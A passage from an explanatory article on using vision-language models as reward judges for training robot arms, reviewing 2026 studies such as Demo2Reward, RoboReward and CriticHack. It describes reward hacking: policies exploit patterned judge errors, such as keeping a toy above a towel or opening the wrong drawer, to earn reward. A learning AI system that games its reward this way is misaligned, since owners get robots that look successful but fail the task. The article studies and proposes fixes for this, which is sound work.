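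The ranking probably overstates the accuracy of the top two models. GPT-5 mini had filtered the artificial examples, keeping only those whose scores it agreed with, and RoboReward was trained on examples made in the same way. On RoboArena's genuine attempts, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.86, slightly worse than the original Qwen3-VL 8B's 0.85. RoboReward 8B still did best there, with 0.77, but its lead over the original model was only about a third as large as on the other videos. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's models judge robots.

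Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a physical WidowX arm on two tasks. Each run started from a policy learned from demonstrations, and the reward came at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
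| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly helped on both tasks, but its gap to the human reward is uncertain because 80% and 90% are only 16 and 18 successes out of 20 trials. In simulation, more accurate reward models also tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy performance. But Tien and colleagues had found reward models with over 95% accuracy that produced bad policies.

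### An opened drawer that scored 2 out of 5

Three errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 show the kind of incorrect scores a robot may have to learn from during training. In one video, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave the attempt 2. In the third, a toy monkey was still hanging from the gripper above a towel at the end, but the model gave the attempt 5.

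The researchers then asked the model to describe each video. It identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans. But for the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back. For the opened drawer, the description ended with the gripper about to take hold. For the toy, it described a placement that the video did not show. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence instead of following what happened.

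False positives and false negatives affect learning differently. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5 of its first 100 attempts. A judge that passes every success and 20% of failures gives out 24 rewards, 19 of them for failures. A judge that misses half the successes but never passes a failure gives out only two or three rewards. The robot learns slowly from so few, but each one reinforces a successful attempt.

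If the judge's errors are random, even the false positives may do limited harm. Let t be the share of successes that the judge passes and f the share of failures. A policy with success rate p then has an average reward of

$$f + (t-f)\,p$$

As long as t is larger than f, a robot that succeeds more often still earns more reward. But a judge's errors usually follow a pattern. If the judge always counts a toy held above the towel as a success, a robot can earn the full reward every time without learning to let go. Training makes that behaviour more common, so the share of false positives grows.

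False negatives can follow a pattern too. If a judge misses every success in which the arm blocks the camera, the robot will learn to finish another way, which may be harmless. If the judge misses all successes, the robot gets no reward and faces the bootstrap problem.

### Reward that rose without a single success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to place a nut on a peg, using Qwen3-VL 8B to judge success at every step. The judge's reward rose during training, but the arm did not complete the task in any of five runs. The judge often reported success while the arm was still carrying the nut.

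Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the judge and leaves the judge itself unchanged. The researchers collect a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation, and mark when each one succeeds. They cut the demonstrations into clips that end at different moments. A second vision-language model looks at clips that the judge got wrong and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new instruction if it scores better on

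$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01\times\text{share of successes passed}$$

Because the weight is small, avoiding false positives counts far more than recognising successes. A perfect instruction scores 1.01, only 0.01 more than one that makes the judge answer "no" to everything. The program therefore repeats the search ten times from different starting points, to avoid ending up with an instruction that never gives a reward.

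| Task | Unfinished clips passed, before → after | Finished clips passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

With the original instruction for the first task, the judge passed unfinished clips more often than finished ones (f > t in the formula above), so completing the task lowered the expected reward. With the new instruction, the judge still missed 85% of finished clips, but every reward it gave on the demonstrations was correct.

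In their main experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues had the model judge each attempt once, at the end. On four simulated Meta-World tasks, including the nut, the rewritten instructions produced better policies than the original ones or any other visual reward they tried, raising success by up to 40%. RoboReward did not produce a useful policy on these tasks. The researchers suspect that its training on videos of real robots transferred poorly to simulation.

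Demo2Reward was also tested on a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a handwritten success test. That test only checked whether the gripper came within about 3 cm of a set position, so it did not confirm that the lid covered the pot.

Some of the rewritten instructions are wrong. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model misidentifies the stick's color when it is next to the gripper. Two alternative instructions for closing a box require the robot to lift the box off the table, which was not part of the task. Both instructions fit the demonstrations, and the policies trained on them did about as well as the other policies. But an owner who wanted the box closed and left in place would find the mistake only by reading the instruction.

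### Measuring progress

A yes-or-no reward gives little guidance to a robot that has just started learning. MARVL tries to reward partial progress by improving the similarity score, and *Large Reward Models* tries to do so by training on more robot data.

Zhou and colleagues retrained CLIP's image encoder on 500 simulated images to make its embeddings depend less on the camera angle. They then divided each task into stages, such as reaching a button and pressing it, and gave each stage a sentence and a goal image. Within a stage, progress is movement along the line from the starting image's embedding to the goal image's embedding. The method keeps this movement and shrinks movement in other directions. If an embedding has moved 3 units along the line and 4 across it, a setting of 0.75 leaves the 3 unchanged and reduces the 4 to 1. Finally, the method suppresses low scores, because a robot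 could otherwise collect small rewards for irrelevant movements.

On eight simulated Meta-World tasks, agents learned faster with MARVL than with earlier similarity rewards, and on some tasks they did better than with the benchmark's handwritten dense reward. However, MARVL adds its score to the simulator's reward for success, so the visual score only had to guide the search, while the simulator determined when a task was complete. Zhou and colleagues did not test MARVL on a physical robot.

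Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three versions of Qwen3-VL, one to compare images, one to estimate progress and one to recognise completion. Their data came from 24 sources, mostly videos of real robots. To avoid labelling progress by hand, they estimated it from elapsed time, so an image from halfway through a video is labelled 50% complete. These labels are inaccurate when a robot spends half the video approaching a drawer and opens it in the last second.

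The trained model's progress estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, were off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.38 for the original Qwen3-VL. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of only 0.27 if the test images were spread evenly over the video, as in training. The model was much better at ranking states, which is what a robot needs from a reward. Given a more advanced and a less advanced state from the simulated test tasks, it usually scored the more advanced one higher.

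In simulation, training on the progress reward raised success from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for the simulator's own reward. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so repeating the training could easily change the ranking. Training on the sum of the three visual rewards gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy.

For the physical trials, Wu, Yuan and colleagues instead recorded 60 attempts per task, scored them afterwards, and trained the policy to imitate the high-scoring attempts. The robot did not learn from rewards while it practised. The table gives success rates over 60 trials per task.

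| Physical task | Starting policy | Scored by original Qwen3-VL | Scored by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The trained model improved performance on all four tasks, while the original model worsened it on two of them. Inaccurate scores evidently hurt performance even when the robot only imitates its own best attempts. But the comparison did not include a policy trained on the same attempts without scores, so some of the improvement may come from more practice data.

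### Physical robots in late 2026

In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model as a judge to improve a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. They left the large vision-language-action model, π0.5, unchanged and trained a small network to correct its movements. The judge compared images from before and after each attempt to determine whether the attempt had succeeded. It also chose the next task from a list, favouring tasks that were possible in the current scene and had low recent success rates. For instance, after the robot put a cube in a bowl, it could practise taking the cube out.

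Across eight tasks, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. People assessed these results independently, so the figures don't depend on the judge used to train the robot. One run completed 456 attempts in six hours without human reward labels, although people had to step in 30 times to fix the scene. The method also needs a robot that already succeeds fairly often, so it would not help one that had never completed a task.

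In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch, with extra rewards for exploration. Their program generates a video of what success should look like, starting from the current scene. It then gives the vision-language judge the initial image, the end of the generated video as an image of success, and the moment of the attempt that looks most like success. On a simulated tap-closing task, adding the image of success raised the judge's accuracy from 42% to 100%. On three tasks with a physical Franka arm, the method outperformed the other visual rewards tested.

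However, the judge recognised 100% of successes when the arm was close to its position in the expert's video, but only 20% when it was far away. Choosing the most similar moment reduces this problem, but a robot that succeeded differently from the expert might still go unrewarded. Progress rewards can also be wrong in unfamiliar scenes, and *VLA-Precision* (2026) warns that such errors by one large progress model can push training in the wrong direction.

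In the *CriticHack* drawer experiment, wrong-object failures rose along with success, and training with RoboReward 8B instead of Robometer had the same effect. The robot had to open the middle drawer, but it sometimes pulled on the upper one, which was already partly open. In the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32. Training makes high-scoring attempts more common at the expense of low-scoring ones, so both kinds of drawer opening increased. The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per row:

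| Reward used in training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer had passed the usual accuracy test. Among the starting policy's attempts, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. It scored a random success above a wrong-drawer failure 54% of the time, but these failures were too rare to lower the average much.

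The last row of the table shows a repair. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, renders the images again and rescores them with Robometer. Because the new images show the wrongly opened drawer in its original position, the average score for wrong-drawer failures in the starting policy's attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The repair needs a simulator during training, but the finished policy can run on a real robot.

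### What the camera misses

All these judges depend on what the images show. The judge in Demo2Reward receives five images per attempt, which are about 25 steps apart in a 100-step Meta-World attempt. A robot that sets a mug down gently and one that slams it onto the table can produce the same five images. Speed is easy to add because the robot's joint sensors measure it, but somebody has to set a limit.

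Force and hidden contact are harder to judge from video, because a gripper covers the part of the object it holds and the video shows little of how tightly it squeezes. Human judges have the same problem, as the example of the gripper hovering in front of the camera showed. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of 53 methods for tasks involving contact, found that 27 used touch sensors and 25 measured forces at the wrist or joints. Touch sensors register contact only on their own surface, and joint measurements require an accurate model of the arm to separate outside forces from those of its own movement.

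*TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward from touch. Sensors on the gripper's two fingers record how their surfaces deform, and a network estimates progress from these recordings. When a simulated robot assembled gears, a visual reward stopped rising once the gripper reached the gear, but the touch reward kept rising until the task was complete. On a physical arm, adding the touch reward to human labels of success raised the success rate from 37% to 97% for picking up a cube, but by only 10 percentage points for inserting a peg.

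Even this reward would not have stopped the simulated scratching robot from pressing too hard on the patient's arm. Wu, Chang and colleagues divide each recording by its own largest value so that the reward works for different objects. This removes information about the absolute force, so a light touch and a crushing grip with the same pattern look identical.

Designers can restrict a robot's behaviour more directly with handwritten limits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), simulated robots without force sensing shoved an object hard enough to slide to its target, or rolled it there. Reward terms based on touch and force sensors greatly reduced this behaviour. The designers set the thresholds, such as 50 newtons for the force sensor.

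Other recent work uses force to control the robot rather than to reward it. *ForceHarness* (2026) estimates force from joint torques on a physical arm without a wrist sensor, for tasks such as wiping a whiteboard and peeling an eggplant. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that touch sensors helped a physical robot more than a wrist camera on three tasks involving contact, but it tested only one robot, with one training run per policy. A reward could use the same measurements, but someone would still have to define how much force is too much.

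### The design work that remains

For short tasks with a visible result, such as opening a drawer, a visual judge can replace the reward formula and most of the labelling. This saves substantial work on a physical robot. To label every attempt in one of the *CriticHack* training runs, a person would have to watch 5,040 attempts.

The task description partly replaces the reward formula, and a short description leaves out just as much. "Cover the pot with the lid" does not specify whether the robot may keep holding the lid. Demo2Reward's longer instruction forbids this, but the program needed demonstrations in which people had marked success. Fang and colleagues wrote the list of tasks and the conditions under which each was possible. Zhou and colleagues used goal images for each stage, which they usually collected by hand, though they had some success with generated images.

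The judge also needs to be tested on the robot it will train, and *CriticHack* proposes a way to do this before training starts. A person sorts between 120 and 512 of the starting policy's attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and the judge scores them all. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The test's result was correct in all nine of the study's comparisons, seven of which were predicted in advance. The test works only for failures that the starting policy already produces and that the person thought to label, so it would not catch a robot that learns to press too hard halfway through training.
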